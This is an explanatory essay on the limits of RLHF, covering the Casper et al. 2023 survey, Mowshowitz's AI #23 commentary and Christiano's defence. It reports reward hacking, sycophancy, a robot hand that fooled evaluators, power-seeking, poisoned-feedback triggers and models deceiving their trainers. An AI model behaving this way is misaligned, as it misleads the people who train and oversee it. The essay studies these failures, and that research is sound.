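# The Limits of RLHF: Casper et al. (July 2023), Zvi Mowshowitz's AI #23 and the News of That Week

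## What RLHF is, and how the paper and the newsletter came about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that score well on the predictions. By mid-2023 this was the standard late stage in making a chatbot. After its first training, a language model only continues text in the style of its source material, mostly web pages. RLHF shifts it towards answers that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's flaws by Casper, Davies and colleagues, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat were all trained with it. In August 2023, the Center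 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* explained that OpenAI also got RLHF data from ordinary users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to ChatGPT's answers.

RLHF addresses a problem that is older than chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more of it. This works for a game with a score, but it is much less clear what the reward should be for a robot that scrambles an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A programmer can write down a rough stand-in, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. Someone could demonstrate the task instead, but many robots have bodies that are hard for a person to control. A person could also score every move, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of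 hours of practice. People can, however, look at two attempts and pick the better one with little effort.

### The three steps

The model being trained is called the policy. For a chatbot, this is the language model that writes the answers. The reward model predicts people's judgements, and the people who judge are called evaluators.

Casper and colleagues describe RLHF in three steps, with a formula for each. They start from a base model, written $\pi_\theta$, which for a chatbot is a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

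The first step is to collect feedback:

$$\underbrace{x_i \sim \pi_\theta}_{\text{draw an example}} \qquad \underbrace{y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)}_{\text{get feedback on it}} \tag{1}$$

Here $x_i$ is an example made up of one or more outputs, and $\sim$ means it is sampled at random from the base model. $\mathcal{H}$ is the human evaluator, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise such as a lapse in attention, and $f$ is the process that turns these into a piece of feedback, $y_i$. With chatbots, $x_i$ is often a pair of conversations and $y_i$ is the evaluator's choice between them.

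This equation rests on a large assumption, that the evaluator's wishes are consistent with some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$, a fixed rule that gives every output a number. The other two steps are meant to recover that rule and act on it. Casper et al. don't believe the assumption. In an appendix they offer a more realistic version of equation (1), with many evaluators instead of one, judgements that vary with context, and evaluators who may see only part of what the model did.

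The second step is to fit the reward model, which means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}, \phi) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(\hat{r}_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)}_{\text{misfit with the feedback}} + \underbrace{\lambda_r(\phi)}_{\text{regularizer}} \tag{2}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of $n$ examples with their feedback. $\hat{r}_\phi(x_i)$ is the reward model's score for an example, and the hat marks it as an estimate of the evaluator's real rule. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the score fits the feedback. The last term, $\lambda_r$, is a regularizer, a penalty that discourages the reward model from fitting chance patterns in the dataset.

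When the feedback consists of comparisons, the usual loss comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts two scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the model gives the first answer a 7.39 / 10.11 = 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's choice. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the evaluator preferred the first answer, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the evaluator preferred the second. The correction to the scores is also about 2.7 times larger in the second case. Over many thousands of comparisons, these corrections move the scores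 towards values that predict evaluators' choices.

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win (a gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points). To allow for human error, they also assume that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

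In the third step the policy itself changes. Its new parameters, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, should make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta_{\mathrm{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{new}}}}\Bigl[\,\underbrace{\hat{r}_\phi(x)}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{\lambda_p(\theta, \theta_{\mathrm{new}}, x)}_{\text{drift penalty}}\,\Bigr] \tag{3}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over outputs $x$ from the new policy. For each output, the equation adds the reward model's score and $\lambda_p$, a term that penalises drift from the base model. Training pushes the total up, so the penalty has to be negative. Without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

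A common choice is

$$\lambda_p = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Say $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new policy gives some answer 20 times the probability that the base model gave it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, the penalty is −0.3, and a reward of 2 counts as 1.7. Averaged over the new policy's outputs, the logarithm in this formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

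Under this penalty, the ideal policy takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{\hat{r}/\beta}$ and rescales the results so the probabilities sum to one. If the base model wrote the two earlier answers, with scores of 2 and 1, equally often, then with $\beta$ at 1 the ideal policy writes the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes the first about 22,000 times as often. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a preference of only 73 to 27 under the reward model into near-certainty in the finished chatbot. Casper and colleagues point to an interpretation of this as Bayesian inference, in which the base model supplies the prior belief and the reward model supplies the evidence.

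In practice developers go round the loop more than once, collecting fresh feedback on the changed policy and refitting the reward model.

### Where the method came from

The survey traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that an observer can learn what people want from how they behave. Machine-learning researchers had worked with human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year Christiano and colleagues, a team mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work with deep neural networks without requiring an impractical amount of human time.

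Their evaluators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. However, each human-feedback result on these tasks comes from a single run, and one of the authors did the judging on two of them. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system never beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of learner trained on the real score, because the evaluators rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

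The more telling demonstrations involved tasks with no score to compare against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the authors made themselves in under an hour. There was no obvious way to write a reward function for a backflip, though anyone can recognise one. The team estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback was no longer the overwhelming expense.

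One of their checks also shows why developers repeat the loop. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the game. The agent optimised that part, so it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

Researchers later applied the method to language models, with evaluators comparing passages of text instead of clips. It was never meant to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, completely. In early 2023 Paul Christiano described RLHF as a "basic solution" to put in place before working on harder problems. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, the post announcing the survey on the forum LessWrong, quoted this but complained that RLHF had instead done more to make models capable and marketable than to lead to sturdier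 safety methods.

### The survey

By 2023, several of the largest AI companies relied on RLHF. Their own staff knew about its weaknesses, but few people had written them up systematically in public. One earlier attempt was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, posted on LessWrong on 29 January 2023. Commenters liked the breadth of the list and wanted it better organised. Segerie then joined the team behind the survey, which took his post into account when designing the paper. He later called the paper the "polished version" of the compendium.

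The team had 32 members, most of them at universities. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, and Xander Davies of Harvard led the project and did the central writing. Another 25 people helped to plan and write it, and five advised, including Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. The team reviewed more than 250 papers. The survey sorts the problems it lists by whether better methods could address them within RLHF. It also covers other safety techniques to use alongside RLHF and details that companies should disclose to auditors or the public.

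The paper's first version went online on 27 July 2023 and a revision followed on 11 September. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the paper the same year and gave it a Survey Certification, a distinction for survey articles. The paper also appeared as a poster at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It is a review and reports no new experiments, so its claims are only as strong as the studies it cites.

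### Mowshowitz and issue 23

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes a long, numbered roundup of AI news each week in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He says he aims to spare readers the need for any other AI newsletter, unless perhaps they work in the field. Each issue consists mostly of excerpts with commentary, under recurring headings that range from everyday uses of language models through jobs and regulation to "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". The discussion of the RLHF survey appears under that last heading.

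Mowshowitz's *AI #23* came out in early August 2023, about a week after the survey's first version. It opens by calling the week slow. Much of the online technology world was watching LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that a team in South Korea had announced in July, and Mowshowitz sent readers to the prediction markets to follow the odds. Other laboratories soon concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor. From the AI news, Mowshowitz picked out the "excellent paper" on RLHF and a new automated attack that got chatbots to ignore their safety training.

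Mowshowitz's commentary goes through the survey nearly item by item, and his first objection concerns equation (1). Casper and colleagues cite revealed preference theory as the root of RLHF. Mowshowitz calls RLHF the "antithesis" of that theory, because it asks people what they prefer, while economists who study revealed preference watch what people choose and disregard what they say. This seems mostly right. An evaluator who picks one of two answers is making a choice of sorts, but unlike a shopper, the evaluator doesn't have to pay for it, and the consequences fall on somebody else.

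Mowshowitz read the July version of the paper, which says that a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled data. In that version the authors classed this problem as tractable, meaning fixable within RLHF. Mowshowitz doubted that it was "all that tractable". In the revised version the authors class it as fundamental.

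## The problems the paper lists, and what makes some of them fundamental

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could reasonably address it within RLHF by using better methods, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers can often reduce a fundamental problem within RLHF but not fully solve it, so they have to use something else or make up for the problem with other safety measures. The labels don't rank problems by danger. For example, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, are classed as tractable.

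Much also depends on what counts as RLHF. The authors require all three steps, so training a chatbot directly on people's written comments, with no reward model in between, falls outside the definition. A footnote describes the line between the two classes as "soft", and an appendix calls five of the placements marginal. In the revised version there are 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental:

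| Stage | Problem | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable |
| Feedback | Evaluators with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable |
| Feedback | Evaluators who deliberately corrupt the data | Tractable |
| Feedback | Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) |
| Feedback | Evaluators who see only part of what happened | Tractable |
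| Feedback | Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental |
| Feedback | Evaluators who can be misled | Fundamental |
| Feedback | Bias in which examples get feedback | Tractable |
| Feedback | Trade-off between cost and quality of data | Fundamental |
| Feedback | Trade-off between richness and efficiency of feedback | Fundamental |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to write as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) |
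| Reward model | One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental |
| Reward model | Misgeneralization, even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) |
| Reward model | Reward hacking | Fundamental |
| Reward model | Checking a reward model is difficult and expensive | Tractable |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do well | Tractable |
| Policy | Inputs designed to make the policy fail | Tractable (marginal) |
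| Policy | Misgeneralization, even with perfect rewards | Fundamental (marginal) |
| Policy | Power-seeking by optimal agents | Fundamental |
| Policy | Biases inherited from the base model | Tractable |
| Policy | Loss of variety in outputs | Tractable |
| Joint training | Reward model and policy distort each other's data | Tractable |
| Joint training | Balancing efficiency against overfitting by the policy | Tractable |

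### Feedback

Evaluators can only judge what they see. Casper and colleagues cite a case from Krakovna and colleagues (2020) in which a robot hand was being trained to grasp an object, and evaluators judged its attempts from flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight so that it only appeared to reach for the object. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable because developers could show evaluators everything the policy observes, though making that information easy to understand may be a challenge.

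Extra information doesn't help if the task is beyond the evaluator, and Casper et al. call this problem fundamental. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people checking a language model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Perry and colleagues found the same year that people overlooked security holes introduced by AI coding assistants. If a system were more capable than its evaluators, it would be very hard to work out in which direction their ratings were wrong, and so to correct for the error. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems well when their work is too large or too hard for people to check directly. Casper et al. conclude in the appendix that solving the problem would mean no longer using human feedback in the way RLHF does.

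Another fundamental problem is that evaluators can be misled. The reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good or true. A wrong answer may get a better rating because it sounds confident, and a flattering answer may get one because it agrees with the evaluator (sycophancy). This can happen without any intent to deceive. If evaluators prefer a misleading style more often than not, the reward model scores it higher and the policy produces more of it.

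Careless mistakes count as tractable, although people will never stop making them, seemingly because random mistakes mostly cancel out. If evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the better answer still wins more comparisons than it loses, and the reward model ranks it higher. Mistakes that many evaluators share are worse. Asking people to pick text that meets certain constraints, for example, can make them prefer evasive answers. Evaluators often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them a reason to hurry, and by 2023 crowd workers were increasingly handing such work to chatbots.

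The company also chooses whose judgement the model learns from. In 2022 OpenAI reported that about half its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that about half were aged 25 to 34. It had selected them for agreement with its own researchers. Santurkar et al. and Hartmann et al. found in 2023 that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, for reasons that remained unclear. The remedy in the appendix is to select and train evaluators better, but, as Mowshowitz objected, somebody still has to decide whom they should represent.

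A malicious evaluator could do more damage by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, which might leave a hidden trigger in the finished model. In 2023 it was unclear how feasible this was with RLHF, though similar attacks on models trained to follow instructions had worked with very few examples.

The remaining two fundamental problems with feedback arise because money and effort are limited. An evaluator could judge many short conversations in the time it takes to judge one long one. Casper and colleagues expect this trade-off to make RLHF less effective in long conversations however companies handle it. Companies on tight budgets are also more likely to use free data from users, which may be biased or poisoned.

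More informative feedback also takes more effort. Choosing between two answers is quick, but the choice carries no information about how much better one of them is. The authors illustrate this with two types of action. Type A is always worth 1, and evaluators always recognise this. Type B is worth 10, but evaluators notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. Even on these perceived values, B averages 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times as much as A. But A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits them perfectly, using the Bradley–Terry formula, will have

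$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

and collecting more comparisons only makes this estimate more precise. Now suppose the base model chose A and B equally often and β, the strictness of the drift penalty, is 0.1. The ideal policy chooses A about 58 times as often as B, since $e^{0.405/0.1}$ is about 58. The average true value of its actions falls from 5.5 before training to about 1.15 afterwards, although evaluators would prefer the typical new action to the typical old one. In the authors' terms, comparisons favour a high median over a high average. The median perceived value is 1 for A and 0 for B.

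If evaluators scored each action instead, B would come out ahead. But people use numerical scales inconsistently, the order of the examples affects their scores, and scoring takes more thought than comparing. A short scale from "very bad" to "very good" is easier, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky showed in 2022 that it can reverse the true ranking when common assumptions fail. Labels mislead if the right label isn't available, and corrections take time and skill. Written comments carry a lot of information, but somebody has to turn them into a reward, and as of mid-2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for large language models.

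### The reward model

RLHF still has to turn good feedback into a number, and the fixed reward function behind equation (1) is a poor match for preferences that change over time. A reward function may not even be the right kind of object to represent them. Researchers can model people more realistically by including their irrational habits, but this can make the reward harder to learn. Casper et al. class the problem as fundamental.

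Adding more people makes the fit worse. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and Bai and colleagues (2022) trained language models with RLHF and report that evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. The usual method treats the disagreement as noise. When 70% of evaluators always prefer blunt answers and 30% always prefer gentle ones, the reward model gets the same comparisons as if every evaluator chose the blunt answer 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy then gives the blunt answer about 4,800 times as often as the gentle one, if both were equally common before RLHF. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2016 that no one can identify a mixture of different reward functions from binary preferences without further context.

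A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from feedback that contains no errors. Suppose the confident answers in a dataset are nearly always the correct ones. A model that rewards confidence will fit the feedback about as well as one that rewards correctness, and the difference will show only later, when they score confident answers that are wrong. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Skalse and colleagues (2023) showed that several reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of feedback.

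Small errors in the reward signal become large once the policy starts to optimise for it. The policy can then score well without doing what the signal was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that developers should expect this by default under fairly mild conditions, and Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that rewards immune to it are very rare in complex environments. Pan and colleagues (2022) found in a set of test environments that reward hacking became more likely as agents grew more capable. Their result is the most worrying for anyone relying on RLHF, because a reward model that works well enough for one policy may fail with a stronger one.

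Developers build a reward model because they don't have the true reward, so they can't check the model against it directly. Instead, they usually train a policy on the reward model and ask people to rate the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so evaluators who missed an error during training are likely to miss it again. Casper and colleagues nonetheless label this problem tractable, which Mowshowitz disputed.

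### The policy, and training both models together

Even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee a good policy. If the intended goal always coincided with something else during training, the policy may competently pursue that other thing once the two differ. Shah and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical system that learns through RLHF to pursue the mechanism that gives out rewards instead of the task. A better reward model wouldn't help, because no reward during training could have distinguished the two goals.

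The argument about power-seeking is more abstract. Resources and influence help with almost any goal, so an agent that maximises its reward has a reason to acquire them. Casper et al. give the example of a question-answering model that influences people so that it can avoid conversations about difficult topics. They also cite sycophancy, which seems a weak example, because flattery wins approval without giving the model much control over anything. In the appendix, they justify calling the problem fundamental in a single sentence, on the grounds that power is useful to agents. Of the ten fundamental problems, this one probably has the least evidence from actual RLHF systems.

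One of the tractable problems with the policy is mode collapse, or loss of variety. A model's original training teaches it to match the spread of answers in its data, but reinforcement learning pushes it to give high-scoring answers nearly every time. This is sometimes an improvement. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer is yes should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth. Losing variety is a problem where people want a spread, such as a balance of men and women in generated stories. OpenAI also found that RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

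Training the reward model and the policy together creates a feedback loop, because the policy determines which outputs evaluators see next. If the reward model overrates a feature, that feature becomes more common in the new data. If it underrates a feature, outputs with that feature disappear, and evaluators can't correct the score. Fresh feedback helps, but collecting it too often wastes the information in earlier labels, and waiting too long lets the policy drift toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

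### Hard cases

The appendix gives a sentence or two of reasoning for each label, and some of the reasons are hard to reconcile. Gathering high-quality examples is labeled fundamental because it unavoidably takes more effort, but checking a reward model is labeled tractable because developers can perform "thorough and expensive evaluations", which also take more effort.

"Tractable" is also an odd label for the problem of inputs designed to make the policy fail. The authors concede that guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks has "empirically been intractable", and they cite Wang and colleagues (2022), who trained programs to exploit weaknesses in professional-level Go systems and beat them. They still call the problem tractable because developers can use robust optimisation, which trains a policy to hold up against the worst inputs. This fits their definition, since a policy hardened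 this way would still be a product of RLHF, but a reader who takes "tractable" in its everyday sense will be too optimistic.

The problem that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society has the opposite difficulty. The appendix calls its classification as fundamental "trivial" and describes the problem as a limit on AI alignment in general. No replacement for RLHF would let one system satisfy groups that want incompatible things. Casper and colleagues compare this with democracy, which also fails to reconcile everyone's preferences but tends to be more acceptable to people than the alternatives. The fundamental label fits better for tasks that evaluators can't judge, where what RLHF lacks would have to come from outside it.

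Reward model misgeneralization is the only problem that was reclassified. The July version listed 14 tractable problems and 9 fundamental ones, and the September revision moved this one to the fundamental group, making the totals 13 and 10. In the appendix, Casper et al. still call it marginal, since better sampling can and should reduce it. They give two reasons for the fundamental label. A finite sample can't perfectly represent an unlimited range of possible inputs, and the situations a model meets in use will always differ from those in training. They defend the label on policy misgeneralization in almost identical words, so the revision at least treats the two problems alike. They don't mention in the revision that the label on reward model misgeneralization had changed, or why.

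Mowshowitz had doubted the July label for a different reason. He argued that the preferences people express differ from the ones they hold, and that training a model on the expressed preferences can't produce the held ones unless the model can tell them apart better than people can. His objection applies to the feedback as much as to the reward model, and better sampling would not resolve it.

### Layered safety and disclosure

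Since RLHF can't fully solve the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend using several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated. They compare these to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three measures each miss 10% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, about one dangerous output in 1,000 gets through all three. If all three miss the same outputs, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single measure.

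Independent safeguards are hard to find, as Casper et al. admit, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. AI systems could help people give feedback, but then someone has to make sure that those systems are aligned. In two experiments the paper cites, people disagreed with AI-generated feedback up to 10% of the time in one and up to 46% in the other. An ensemble of reward models can flag outputs on which the models disagree, but it seems unlikely to help with errors they all learned from the same evaluators. Human reviewers testing the finished model may have the same blind spots as the evaluators who trained it.

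Other measures depend less on anyone's approval of the output. Developers can search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them, or use detectors to flag unusual inputs. They can also filter or annotate the base model's training text to leave less to undo later. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could in principle expose a bad decision process behind a good-looking answer. In 2023 it was far from doing so reliably, and the paper describes understandable explanations of AI behaviour as an unsolved problem.

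The other proposal is disclosure. Companies that use RLHF for high-stakes systems should, in the authors' view, give the public or auditors the following details:

- what data went into the base model's original training
- how the company selected and trained its evaluators
- how it chose the examples for feedback, and how it guarded against poisoning if they came from users
- what types of feedback it collected
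- how it checked the quality of the feedback and the agreement between evaluators
- the loss function for the reward model, and whether it treats disagreement as noise
- results from testing the reward model
- results from testing the policy, including for risky abilities such as deceiving people
- reports on internal and external audits
- the risks and failures the company expects
- plans for monitoring the system after release and correcting failures

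Tests of both models should include red teaming, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Most of the items correspond to problems on the list. For example, an auditor who knows that a company collected only comparisons and treated all disagreement as noise can predict that the model will favour majorities and ignore how strongly people feel. The paper doesn't specify who should enforce any of this. A commenter on *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* asked whether the case for transparency was any stronger for RLHF than for other safety techniques. The reply from the authors' side was that the core advantages of transparency aren't unique to RLHF, though some of the items are.

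Mowshowitz wanted companies to publish the results of RLHF but objected to disclosing the methods. RLHF makes models more useful as well as better behaved, and he worried that revealing how a leading company does it would be a "de facto capabilities transfer" to everyone else. Casper and colleagues accept that publishing some details could spread technology that people might misuse. They reply that a company can often describe its safety measures without revealing anything others could implement, and can otherwise disclose the details privately to auditors.

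Private disclosure deals with most of that worry, provided the auditors keep the secrets. It does less about another of Mowshowitz's concerns, that companies would choose procedures that look good to politicians or regulators and neglect the most serious risks. He compared this to RLHF on people. Like the human evaluators in RLHF, auditors have limited time and incomplete information, and a company can learn what earns a good report from them.

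## Whether RLHF is enough to align an AI

Casper and colleagues regard RLHF as useful but warn against relying on it alone. Much of the case for that view comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. RLHF rewards a model for producing what people approve of.
2. People sometimes approve of the wrong thing, because they make mistakes or because an answer misleads them.
3. Strong optimization for approval finds the outputs where approval and quality come apart.
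4. The gap between approval and quality widens as models become more capable than their evaluators.

If all four are true, RLHF will be least reliable on the most capable systems, where mistakes could do the most harm. It could still be good enough for a chatbot whose answers people can check.

### How well the premises hold up

RLHF rewards approval almost by definition, since the reward model learns from people's judgements. In the mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a system that learns from human rewards ends up doing a task as often as people reward it, whether that is never, always, or, where people are divided, part of the time.

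Developers could collect richer feedback than a choice between two answers. Mowshowitz thought that written comments were the most promising kind and that a good enough language model could help process them. But comments still reflect what the evaluator approves of, and an evaluator can't object to a false claim they haven't noticed.

Few defenders of RLHF deny that people approve of bad answers, but they have a better objection, which is that the alternatives are worse. Casper et al. accept that RLHF can lead to less reward hacking than rewards programmers write by hand. One LessWrong commenter argued that rewards from RLHF can be optimized further than earlier ones before something goes wrong. The commenter saw the crux as whether they could be optimized far enough for AI to automate most alignment research. This framing seems right because it makes the question one of degree.

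A numerical example illustrates the premise about strong optimization. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's answers is misleading and scores 3, while the rest score 2. Under the drift penalty described earlier, 0.27% of the ideal policy's answers are misleading when β is 1. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that share to 96%.

A strict drift penalty therefore holds the problem back, but it also holds back an excellent answer that is equally rare and scores 3, because the formula treats the two the same. A developer who wants a model much better than the base model has to loosen the penalty. Koller (2026) proved a related result in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* for models trained on automatically checked tasks. These models' written reasoning can drift into strange or seemingly nonsensical language, and developers can't limit that drift without also limiting the expected reward.

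Actual training may stop well short of the ideal policy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how fast a behaviour spreads under GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, $L$ is the logarithm of its odds, $g$ is its advantage in reward over the other answers, and $k$ is a constant for the training recipe. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all answers and about 0.001 for one in every 1,000, so the rare behaviour initially spreads about 250 times more slowly. Training therefore finds flaws that a model already comes across fairly often much sooner than rare ones. The same report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning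 was some guide to its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency could change dramatically.

Collecting fresh labels is another defence. If the reward model has overrated misleading answers, evaluators can mark them down once the policy starts to produce them. This is probably the best reply when the error is in the reward model. But if the answers misled the evaluators the first time, they will most likely do so again.

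The premise that models will outgrow their evaluators is partly a forecast, and AI-assisted evaluation is the main hope for preventing that. An assistant could point out errors that a person would miss but could then confirm, such as a security hole in a program. In a proposal called debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. These methods should extend the range of tasks people can supervise, though nobody knows how far. They help less when no quick check exists, as with advice whose results take years to appear, and an assistant that learned from the same evaluators may miss the same errors they do.

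### Mowshowitz: one problem in many guises

Mowshowitz thought much of the survey repeated a single problem, that you get what you optimize for. He doubted that "reward hacking" was a fair name, because a model that maximises its reward is doing what it was trained to do. It is no more hacking than a player who wins a game with moves that make no sense in the game's story.

Mowshowitz's reading fits most of the problems with feedback and reward models, but it fits policy misgeneralization less well, because in that case the developers don't get what they optimized for even though the rewards are correct.

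Mowshowitz's complaint that RLHF is the opposite of revealed preference also has a practical side. He thinks good feedback depends on understanding the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer itself, as any parent knows. In his view, a child given the kind of feedback language models get would soon turn out badly. But feedback that takes the thinking into account would be prohibitively expensive at the scale training needs.

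Mowshowitz also thought two of the problems the paper calls tractable are harder than that. One was mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs. He argued that it happens to people too, since anyone who depends on approval learns what gets it, and that the only known way to avoid it is not to care much what others think. The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't evidence about language models, and developers can at least measure variety and reward it.

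The other was checking a reward model, which Casper and colleagues call difficult and expensive. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knows how to check one for a system smarter than people, even in theory and with almost unlimited resources. He seems right about such systems, but the paper's label is more defensible for the chatbots of 2023 on questions with known answers.

Mowshowitz worried most that progress on RLHF could do harm. Better RLHF makes models more useful, so it advances capabilities, but he expected it to fail when people need it most. Until then, it could make models seem safer than they are. That same week, researchers found an automated way to defeat safety training across several companies' models.

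Readers' replies were less combative. Under the survey's announcement, one commenter said that most earlier explanations of RLHF's problems had been short and informal, and another listed missing citations. A reader of Mowshowitz's issue said that an AI that reliably follows a policy is only as good as whoever wrote the policy, and expected companies and governments to write bad ones.

### Christiano's defence

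Paul Christiano had answered several of these criticisms six months before the survey, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the highly rated ones. He did not claim that RLHF was enough, and he expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well only until it could get away with something worse.

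Before 2017, however, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and they had little interest in how it might fail later. Debate and other, more ambitious methods also need to learn a reward from an expensive overseer, so researchers had to get that part working anyway. Once it worked, they could test predictions about failure that had previously rested only on argument.

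Christiano also answered the charge that RLHF covers up problems by making bad behaviour look good. He pointed out that researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model with weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model fooling its overseers. If RLHF didn't exist, he expected companies to hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes rather than look for deeper ones. His reply is persuasive about researchers, but it does less to answer Mowshowitz's worry about false confidence among customers and politicians, who won't be running those experiments.

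The harshest exchange in the comments was about capabilities. Christiano had written that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its easy chat interface and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. By the end, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2% to 5%, and estimated that its release had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would do more harm than typical AI spending.

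Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile conversations made news in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its behavior is decent evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, and Habryka seems to have had the better case on that narrower question.

Christiano conceded that if the whole approach couldn't work, that would be a powerful argument against his research, since most of its benefits would disappear. But he thought nearly all the arguments for failure applied only to systems beyond human level, and it was unclear how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. He also didn't think every improvement to RLHF counted as alignment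 work. He wanted to see projects such as training models to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the answers.

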